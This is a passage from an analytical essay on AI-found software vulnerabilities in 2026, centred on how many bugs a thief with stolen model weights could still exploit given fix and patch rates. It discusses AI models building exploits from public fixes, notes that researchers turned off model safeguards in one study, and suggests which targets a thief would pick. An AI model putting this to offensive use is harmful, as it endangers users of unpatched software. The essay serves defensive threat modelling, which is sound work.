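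A decline in reports also doesn't mean that a program is nearly free of bugs. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls adding a networking feature to OpenBSD in November 1998 with a mistake in how it compared signed integers. This appears to be the 27-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found. It would have been in the code for almost all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

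### The case that the surge will end

Security engineers call the flood of AI findings in 2026 the "vulnpocalypse". Some expect it to end once models have searched existing code. Lbath and colleagues attribute this view to Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, and to discussion at the 2026 Linux maintainers' summit, reported by LWN.net. The graph Adkins posted on 5 August is conceptual, so it illustrates what she expects but provides no evidence for it. Lbath and colleagues note that such forecasts assume vulnerabilities are sparse.

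The main precedent is earlier bug-finding software. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises an August talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project, who said that fuzzers and code analysers also produced a large batch of bugs at first. He expected about 18 busy months this time. He attributed the current bugs to decades of underinvestment in security, which would make them a backlog that developers can eventually clear.

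Fuzzing is only a partly reassuring precedent. Bugs remained after fuzzing campaigns, but Böhme and Falk found that each additional one tended to cost much more to find than the last. A surge of discoveries can therefore end while many bugs are left, because nobody is willing to pay to find them. A thief who cares about one valuable target might be willing to pay.

In November, Linus Torvalds saw a possible turning point in BPF, the part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs in a restricted environment. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), BPF's lead developer had told him that fixes were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

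This would be good news for BPF's maintainers, but it isn't yet evidence that BPF is running out of bugs. If developers receive 20 reports a week and fix 25 bugs, the backlog shrinks even if the reports could continue for ever. Evidence that bugs are running out would be fewer new reports while people search just as hard.

Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview on Firefox supports the narrower claim that a company with a strong model and its own developers can fix bugs much faster than before. Lbath and colleagues list Mozilla, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team as vendors that shipped many times more fixes after searching their own code, but warn that the number of fixes doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw shortly before Pwn2Own in May. If Mythos Preview had already searched that code, it had missed a bug that another company's model could find.

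The number of flaws Microsoft fixes each month hasn't levelled off either. Microsoft fixed 206 in June, 622 in July and 974 in September, each a record, according to the report that Slashdot quotes. It may be clearing its backlog faster, or it may still be discovering how large the backlog is.

### The case that fixing bugs one by one won't be enough

In July, Alex Gaynor, a security engineer at Anthropic, made a different argument in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. He says that a new search method can reveal more bugs than a team can check, fix and distribute patches for, though he doesn't claim that the supply is endless. The team then either fixes a more or less random sample and hopes that attackers don't find the rest, or gives up all its other work to keep fixing bugs.

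Some kernel developers were already under this kind of pressure. In November, Lorenzo Stoakes cut back his reviewing and told The Register that AI had gone from a weekly occurrence to half of what he saw in review.

Gaynor's solution is to remove whole types of bug at once. He helped a team with a few hundred thousand lines of old code in which every database query was open to SQL injection. The team wrote one safe function for running queries, moved all the queries to it instead of examining each one, and added an automatic check that rejected any other method. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and stopped developers from reintroducing them.

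Such a change works against a thief even if the two sides' searches overlap little, because it removes bugs that nobody has found yet. There is good evidence for this in Android, where Google has been writing new code in languages that prevent most memory errors. Lbath and colleagues report that these errors fell from 76% of Android's platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Some flaws, such as a mistaken rule about who may read a file, have no equally neat solution, but Gaynor says better tools can still make them less likely to recur.

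In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, accepts the basic argument that a codebase's bugs could run out. AI tools find bugs that already exist, so fixing them leaves fewer, and running the same tools on new code should catch mistakes earlier. But fixes and new features introduce bugs of their own, AI-written fixes are sometimes wrong, and next year's tools will find bugs that this year's missed. He doesn't know how long the tools will keep improving.

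Stenberg proposed two signs that a project is approaching zero bugs. Developers should have fewer bugs to fix, and the vulnerabilities reported should be very recent ones. In April 2026, neither curl's number of bugfixes nor the average age of its vulnerabilities had started to fall. He concluded that curl wasn't close to zero bugs, but acknowledged that one project is weak evidence.

The average age he plotted also changes slowly, because it covers every vulnerability in curl's history. If a project had 180 past vulnerabilities with an average age of eight years, and the next 20 were all brand new, the average would fall only to 7.2 years. The ages of the latest finds would show a change much sooner.

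Later reports support his conclusion. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that a release due on 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email. Stenberg thought that someone else would probably have found them if curl hadn't signed up.

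The severity ratings are more encouraging than the totals. Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of the 45 findings as low and one as medium. Serious bugs in curl may be becoming rare, while minor ones remain common. A single scan is limited evidence of this, though, since curl had brought forward its October release because of one significant flaw.

### Why counting finds can mislead

Stenberg's two signs can point in different directions. Suppose that developers of a program add ten bugs every month, and that people find and fix 2% of the bugs in it each month. The number in the code settles at 500, because 2% of 500 is ten. Then an AI tool raises the share found and fixed to 20%:

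| | Before the tool | First month | Thirteenth month | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the code | 500 | 500 | 81 | 50 |
| Found and fixed that month | 10 | 100 | 16 | 10 |
| Average age of those finds | 49 months | 49 months | 28 months | 4 months |

The tool causes a tenfold surge in finds, which then passes. In the long run, people find ten bugs a month, the same as before and the same as the rate at which developers add them, although the program contains only a tenth as many bugs as it did. The lasting visible change is in the ages of the bugs found, so age is the more informative of Stenberg's signs.

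The first month's results also don't predict later ones. If the program had 50,000 bugs and the tool found 0.2% of them each month, it would also find 100 in the first month, and after a year it would still be finding almost as many each month. In 2026, most projects were probably still too early in the process for anyone to tell these cases apart.

### What the vulnerability records show

The broadest evidence comes from a study by Lbath and colleagues, led by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They counted 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total was still rising in October 2026, when it reached 16,949, compared with 4,302 in January. The share rated critical or high also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

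They also measured the ages of bugs across many projects, much as Stenberg had for curl. From July to October, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate. If the existing code were nearly out of bugs, such old ones should have become rare. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date.

Most of this increase followed the rise in records of all kinds. Old bugs' share of the dated records grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the researchers could date only 2% to 3% of records, so the result may not hold for most software. The result does cover several kinds of software, including Windows and open-source packages.

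The growth in records doesn't measure how much each search finds, because many more people were searching. Among records that name a finder, the number of different finders grew by a factor of 2.6 while the number of records grew by a factor of 2.1, so the average finder had about a fifth fewer records than a year earlier. Scarcer bugs could explain that drop, but so could an influx of newcomers, since 70% of the credits went to people with no earlier record, who probably find fewer bugs each. One can't tell whether bugs were becoming harder to find without knowing how much effort people put into searching.

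The breakdown by publisher is more informative. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software, while outside organisations such as bounty programmes issued 1.6 times as many. Owners already had access to their own code, so the sudden increase in their records suggests that AI tools exposed an existing backlog of bugs. How much of that backlog remains is still unknown.

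### Running out for one model or for all of them

The gap between OpenAI's July and October searches of the Linux kernel suggests that a codebase can run out of bugs that one model can find while still containing many that another model could find.

This is less of a problem if the thief steals the model the defenders used. The stolen copy doesn't improve on its own, although the thief can retrain it or build a better harness for it. The defenders may get a newer model and find bugs that the stolen one can't. A stolen model probably becomes less useful to a thief as defenders keep searching old code, if they fix what they find.

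New code helps the thief. Torvalds estimated in May that the last two Linux kernel releases had about 20% more commits, or sets of changes, than earlier ones, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*. Some of those commits fixed bugs, but any of them could have added one. Defenders can search code before its release, but a thief who runs the stolen model on each release may still find a flaw that the defenders' run happened to miss.

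Faulty fixes also leave bugs for the thief to find. For *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected working exploits for four types of flaw in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. They ran each exploit against the repaired version of the package when they could find one. In two packages, the exploit still worked on the latest release, although the public advisory listed the flaw as patched.

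Afonso and colleagues point out that a fix that blocks the known exploit may still leave a similar one open. The package may also have other flaws of the same kind. Their collection has 1,159 exploits for 965 packages, so some packages have had several flaws of these four types. A thief could reasonably begin with packages that have recently published a fix and look for the same mistake elsewhere in them.

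The median size of vulnerable packages in the collection also rose from about 250 lines of code in 2021–2022 to 6,100 in 2026. Researchers may have found most of the flaws in small packages and moved on to larger ones, which would be a form of local depletion. Or AI tools may have made large packages practical to search. Both explanations could be true, and neither would mean that the large packages had few flaws left.

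### What falling yields would prove

Suppose a defender runs the same search on a program every week, and each run adds fewer bugs to the list. By the Good–Turing method, the next run will probably add few as well, whether it is run by the defender or by a thief who has copied the search. A defender can collect this useful evidence before any theft happens.

Repeated searches would eventually stop finding new bugs even if nobody fixed anything, because later runs would keep returning bugs that earlier runs had found. A lack of new finds therefore doesn't prove that the bugs are gone. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed the bugs in only 5% to 26% of the reports that several large search programmes sent them in bulk. A defender could have an almost complete list of a codebase's findable bugs while someone with a stolen copy of the model could still exploit most of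 them.

Falling yields are also weak evidence about bugs that the search can't detect. Suppose a program has 100 bugs that a harness can detect and 300 that it can't, and each run finds half of the detectable bugs not yet found. After seven runs, fewer than one detectable bug remains on average, and the search looks finished. A thief whose harness can detect half of the other 300 could find up to 150 bugs that the defender had never seen.

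Yields may also fall because the defender has cut the budget, the harness has begun to skip files it has already checked, or the model has started refusing some requests. To rule these out, a defender could add to the search old versions of programs whose known flaws the model is unlikely to have memorised. If the search still finds those flaws at the usual rate, it probably hasn't become weaker.

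Bugs that other people report later are a better test of what the search missed. If outsiders report 20 vulnerabilities over the following year and 18 were already on the defender's list, the list probably covers most of what those people could find. If only five were on it, the defender stopped too early or searched too narrowly. Even with 18 out of 20, a thief who has a stronger model than the outsiders had, or who searches in a way none of them tried, could still find many bugs that the defender missed.

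## What a thief with the same model could still use

Until a fix reaches the machine under attack, a bug that defenders know about is as useful to a thief as one they missed. Suppose that a thief's search finds 100 bugs and that the defenders already have 80 of them on their list. If developers have fixed a quarter of the 80, the thief can still use 80 bugs: the 20 that the defenders missed and 60 that are waiting for a fix. If they have fixed nine tenths, 28 remain. Write *o* for the share of the thief's finds that the defenders know about, and *f* for the share of those that developers have fixed:

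Usable bugs = thief's finds × (1 − *o* × *f*)

For a thief with 100 finds, this gives:

| Share that defenders know about | 5% fixed | 25% fixed | 90% fixed | All fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 88 | 55 | 50 |
| 80% | 96 | 80 | 28 | 20 |
| 95% | 95 | 76 | 15 | 5 |

A thorough search achieves little if defenders are slow to fix what they find. Raising the overlap from 50% to 95% takes only about 11 bugs away from the thief when defenders have fixed a quarter of the bugs they know about, compared with about 40 when they have fixed 90%.

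A defender who knows about 80 of the 100 bugs and has fixed a quarter of those 80 could search again and find the other 20. Fixing a quarter of those 20 would remove only five more bugs. Fixing half of the original 80 instead of a quarter would remove another 20.

The formula gives every bug equal weight, but developers usually try to fix the most dangerous ones first. The bugs left for the thief are therefore probably worth less, on average, than the ones already fixed.

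### How many reported bugs get fixed

Lbath and colleagues compared what share of the vulnerabilities reported by each programme had been fixed by about the start of November 2026. The last column below applies each programme's fix rate to the example, in which defenders know about 80 of the thief's 100 bugs. Patch the Planet is OpenAI's open-source programme with Trail of Bits, and Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities.

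| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed | Usable bugs in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | 96 |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm first | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | 80 |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | 81 |
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% | 25 |

These programmes differ in their targets and in the severity, validity and age of their reports, so the table doesn't show that Google's approach would have got 94% of Anthropic's bugs fixed. Some of the reports that Anthropic sent directly may be wrong, in which case there is no bug to fix. Many were also recent. Anthropic sent more than two thirds of all its reports after 22 May.

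The gap in fix rates between large and small programmes is older than AI bug hunting. Between 2019 and 2023, developers fixed 26% of the reports from Google's syzbot within 90 days. Project Zero, a team of human researchers at Google, got 93% of its reports from 2019 to 2021 fixed.

All these rates are shares of reported bugs, and a model may find far more bugs than anyone reports. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what its models find in open-source software. On 2 November the count was 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had fixed 629, fewer than 2% of all candidates. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed. The rate could be lower for the rest, because the firms reviewed the most severe ones first, but most are probably real. A thief who repeated the search would therefore find most of the same bugs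 still open, unless other people had fixed them. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, identified 18 of Anthropic's findings that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

Maintainers are fixing a larger share of reported vulnerabilities, but the backlog is also growing. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted figures showing that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, or 6%, by 22 May. By November the share fixed had doubled to 12%, while the number still unfixed had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

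Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports, so most of them know about these bugs. Anthropic thinks the bottleneck is the number of people available to check reports and to write and distribute fixes. Pesoli and colleagues predicted this in May, arguing that once candidate bugs become easy to find, the bottleneck is confirming them, reviewing patches and preparing releases. Sending a patch with the report may help. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet submitted, although its engineers may have written patches mainly for the bugs that were easiest to fix.

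Companies that search their own code do better, because the people who find a bug work with the people who can fix it. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs in Firefox 150. Google's Chrome team also fixes AI-reported bugs quickly. In 2026 its median time to fix a bug reported from outside the company was 36 to 45 days, depending on the quarter, and 16 to 26 days if the report named an AI system as the finder.

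Fixes take longer across the wider industry. In a sample of bugs that the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) reported to vendors, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. These medians cover only bugs that vendors fixed.

Attackers sometimes try to exploit a flaw while a fix is in progress. Lbath and colleagues mention a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in the autumn of 2026. Someone tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

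### From a public fix to an installed one

In open-source software, the patch gap often begins before users can install a fix, because the corrected code becomes public before the release that contains it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median wait of 19 days between the two for 18 Firefox fixes. Users then take time to update. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's computers and forces a restart on day 11.

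Other machines stay unpatched for much longer. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable computers, which found that silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half the machines, while updates installed by hand took 41 days. They also cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

The calculation therefore needs a third share, *i*, for the machines that have installed a given fix:

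Usable bugs on an average machine = thief's finds × (1 − *o* × *f* × *i*)

In the example with nine tenths of the known bugs fixed, suppose half the machines have installed every fix and the other half have installed none. The updated machines have 28 usable bugs and the others have all 100, for an average of 64. A thief who can tell them apart would attack the machines without the fixes, so the average understates the danger to anyone who updates late.

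Some devices get fixes late or never. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, points out that a lot of older software, including the software in internet-connected devices, has no security team to update it, and that some of it can't be patched at all. Xiao and colleagues add industrial control systems and medical devices, which owners can often update only at fixed times. Even if defenders find more bugs, unpatched machines stay exposed unless someone replaces them or cuts them off from attackers.

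### Attacks built from public fixes

Developers have long relied on attackers needing time and expertise to turn a public fix into a working attack, but attackers using AI models now need much less of both.

Xiao and colleagues gave several Claude models the fixes for the 18 Firefox flaws and for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from the Firefox fixes, the first in just under an hour. It built another eight from the Windows fixes, at an average cost of about $2,000. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the public models tested, built two for Firefox and none for Windows.

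The Firefox test used one component of the browser on its own, and a real attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the attack and avoid detection. The test measures one stage of an attack, though that stage used to be one of the slowest.

By October, attackers no longer needed a restricted model to build attacks from published fixes. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in a summary on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks for six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each cost roughly $1,000.

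The set of remaining bugs defined at the start, those the thief found that have no installed fix, is therefore too small for a machine that updates late, because it leaves out bugs the thief can learn about only from the fixes. Suppose the defenders found 200 bugs, including 80 of the thief's 100, and published fixes for 180 of them, including 72 of the shared ones. The other 108 fixes would reveal bugs that are new to the thief. On a machine with none of the fixes installed, the thief could use up to 208 bugs instead of 100. The real number would be lower, since even Mythos Preview failed with more than half the fixes it was given, but the defenders' extra finds would still have made that machine less safe.

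Hiding the details of a bug gives limited protection. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But the models that Xiao and colleagues tested never saw those reports and needed only the corrected code.

Evidence of faster attacks in practice is mixed. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream, whose team saw an attacker build an exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and then use it against government customers. Lbath and colleagues found no general change in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. For vulnerabilities listed within 90 days, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from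 2022 to 2026. The 2026 figure includes only vulnerabilities published by mid-July, so it would miss any change in the autumn. The catalogue also covers only detected attacks.

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that drop came before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so something else must have caused it.

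### What the thief gains

It is unclear how much a thief gains by escaping the developer's refusals, account checks and monitoring. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how much misuse identity checks prevent, and people who use open-weight models already avoid these checks. Xiao and colleagues turned off the safeguards Anthropic uses on its public models, as a thief could, and some of the models then built working attacks. But they didn't repeat the test with the safeguards on, so the results don't show how much the safeguards would have stopped.

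The thief can also choose what to search. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview searched their own products and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's terms shut out companies controlled from China or Russia, including makers of phones, routers and cameras. Many smaller companies elsewhere had no access either. If no defender has searched a program with the model, *o* is zero and all 100 of the thief's finds are usable, even if repeated searches of other programs turn up mostly the same bugs. This follows from the arithmetic, but no published study has compared how many bugs a frontier model finds in code that defenders skipped and in code they had already searched.

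The most familiar argument that attackers have the advantage is that they may need only one flaw. Suppose each remaining bug has an independent 5% chance of being usable against a particular target. With 80 bugs left, the thief has a 98% chance of having at least one that works. With 28 left, the chance is still 76%, and with five it is 23%. Fixing most of the bugs therefore hinders a thief who needs one much less than a thief who wants many.

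However, an attacker who only needs a way in may not need a new bug. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and by abusing credentials, such as stolen passwords, in 22%. The bugs a stolen model finds matter most against targets that have already blocked the easier ways in.

### What the defenders have

A software company has its own source code, test suites and bug records, while a thief who has taken only the weights may have just the finished program. This should help the company, but it is unclear how much. Xiao and colleagues expected the Windows test to be much harder because the models had no source code, yet Mythos Preview built eight attacks from 21 Windows fixes and eight from 18 Firefox fixes. The two sets of bugs were different, and in both cases a fix had already shown where to look. Source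 code could matter more in a search without that help, though for open-source software both sides have it.

Defenders can also run the search more than once. Judging by the repeated-run experiments described earlier, a defender who makes ten runs to a thief's one usually misses few of the thief's finds, if both search in a similar way. A thief with enough computing power can repeat searches too, so repetition gives the defender an advantage only if the defender spends more or starts sooner.

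The defence with the best evidence is removing whole types of bug at once. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and rated the evidence as strong for only one, using programming languages that prevent memory errors, as Google does for new Android code. Other measures had moderate support. Removing unneeded parts of the Linux kernel cut the amount of code open to attack by 50% to 85%. None of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against an attacker using AI.

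Dividing software into compartments also weakens the argument that one flaw is enough. Suppose that an attacker has to break through three separate parts of a system, each with the same number of remaining bugs and the same 5% chance per bug:

| Bugs left in each part | Chance of a usable bug in one part | Chance of a usable bug in all three |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98% | 95% |
| 28 | 76% | 44% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |

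Fixing bugs and dividing software into compartments work much better together than either does alone. With 80 bugs in each part, the barriers hardly help, and with a single barrier, even five bugs leave the thief a reasonable chance of getting through. The 5% figure is invented, and real barriers may share a weakness that lets one bug defeat all of them. But Chrome has had some success keeping websites in separate compartments. After it introduced this, reports of one type of bug that lets a site reach another site's data fell from nine to two in six months.

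Finally, defenders can start first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. This head start is the only one of these advantages that anyone has studied across many companies while a restricted model was in use.

### Project Glasswing's first six months

Mosk examined whether early access to Mythos Preview changed who found vulnerabilities first. The 13 organisations with access in the study were the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared the change in their published vulnerabilities after April 2026 with the change at firms that lacked access. The difference estimates the model's effect, as long as published vulnerabilities would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

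The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded throughout. A second group of 26 large firms from other countries was more similar to the Glasswing partners, but some of them may have gained access when the programme expanded in June, so that comparison stops at the end of May.

The Glasswing group's disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more per firm each month, and its disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose even more. The increase was only about 40% relative to the other large firms, and it was not statistically significant in one of Mosk's two tests. The shorter period of this second comparison probably explains part of the gap, since the increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Another likely reason is that the large non-Chinese firms could use good public models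 from American companies.

The model seems to have helped companies find bugs themselves. The average Glasswing firm published about four internally found vulnerabilities a month before it had access and 32 afterwards. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly because of people who weren't credited with any vulnerabilities in 2024.

Established bug hunters moved to other vendors' code. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. The companies may now have been finding the bugs first, which would be rediscovery that duplicate counts miss. But part of the decline may have started before the launch, and the surge in reports from newcomers suggests outsiders could still find plenty of bugs in the same code.

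The results on attacks are harder to interpret. Relative to both comparison groups, the share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting when they became public fell by 60% to 70%, but the number of such zero-days did not change significantly. A rise in disclosures could lower the share by more than half even if no attacks were prevented. The firms had about four zero-days a month, which would be 1.1% of the around 380 vulnerabilities they published each month before the launch. If disclosures rise by 120% and the number of zero-days stays at four, the share falls to 0.5%.

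Mosk's abstract concludes that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them, but the body of the paper is more cautious. It explains that the fall in the share is what one would expect from adding many bugs that attackers weren't using, and that the data don't yet show defenders getting to attackers' bugs first. Any such effect would probably appear later, because before the launch attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Attackers used only four zero-days a month, so even a large fall in that number would be hard to detect.

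The companies did not become slower at fixing the bugs that ZDI reported to them, but this doesn't cover vulnerabilities they had found and not yet published. At about 470 additional disclosures a month, Mosk's 13 firms would need at least 21 months to publish the 10,000 or more serious flaws that Anthropic's partners had found by June, although partners outside this group found some of them.

For a defender worried about theft, the main limitation is that the attackers in this study didn't have the model. They may have failed to exploit the additional bugs only because they couldn't find them, and a stolen copy would change that. The study also tracks fixes that vendors issued, not whether users installed them. It provides reasonable evidence that early access helps companies find more bugs, but almost no evidence about how many a thief with the same model could still use.

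### When the theft happens

Most of the protection from a head start depends on how far the defenders have got when the thief begins. Suppose that they find the 80 shared bugs at a steady pace over four months, and that each fix reaches the machines two months after the find. If the thief can search at once, the usable bugs on the day of the theft are:

| Date of theft | Found by defenders | Usable if they fix 25% | Usable if they fix 90% |
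|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search begins | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two months in | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| End of the search | 80 | 90 | 64 |
| Two months later | 80 | 80 | 28 |

Halfway through the search, the defenders have found 40 of the bugs, but the thief can still use every bug. The head start makes a large difference only after the search is over, and it never does if developers fix only a quarter of the bugs.

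Stealing the model early helps a thief only if they also use the bugs early. A thief who takes the weights on the first day but waits six months to use the bugs has the same 28 or 80 left as someone who steals the weights after six months. But a later patch doesn't recover data stolen in attacks during those six months.

A thief could steal the model before any outside defender has it. Glasswing's launch partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement in April, and Anthropic must have had it for longer. A thief who copied it before the partners got it would have had a head start on everyone except Anthropic.

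A stolen model also loses value as open-weight models catch up, because other attackers can then download something similar. Estimates of the delay range from about four to eight months:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts two leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.
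- Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its index of cyber tests.
- Lbath and colleagues estimate about eight months from twelve security benchmarks.

The delay for a particular model can differ from these averages. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, which suggests that other models would take unusually long to match it. Yet Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months after partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own test of browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. A model can catch up at one task while remaining behind on a broader set. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had perhaps four months in which few other attackers could do comparable work on browsers, and possibly longer for other kinds of software.

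Defenders can compare this delay with their own repair times. Chrome fixes outside reports in about six weeks and updates itself, so most users should be protected well within four months of a report. For other software, ZDI's figures suggest that vendors take three to four months to produce a fix, and large organisations can take another six to install it. The total is at least nine months, longer than any of the three estimates. Many computers would therefore still be open to attack when a comparable model became free to download, even if nobody had stolen the original.
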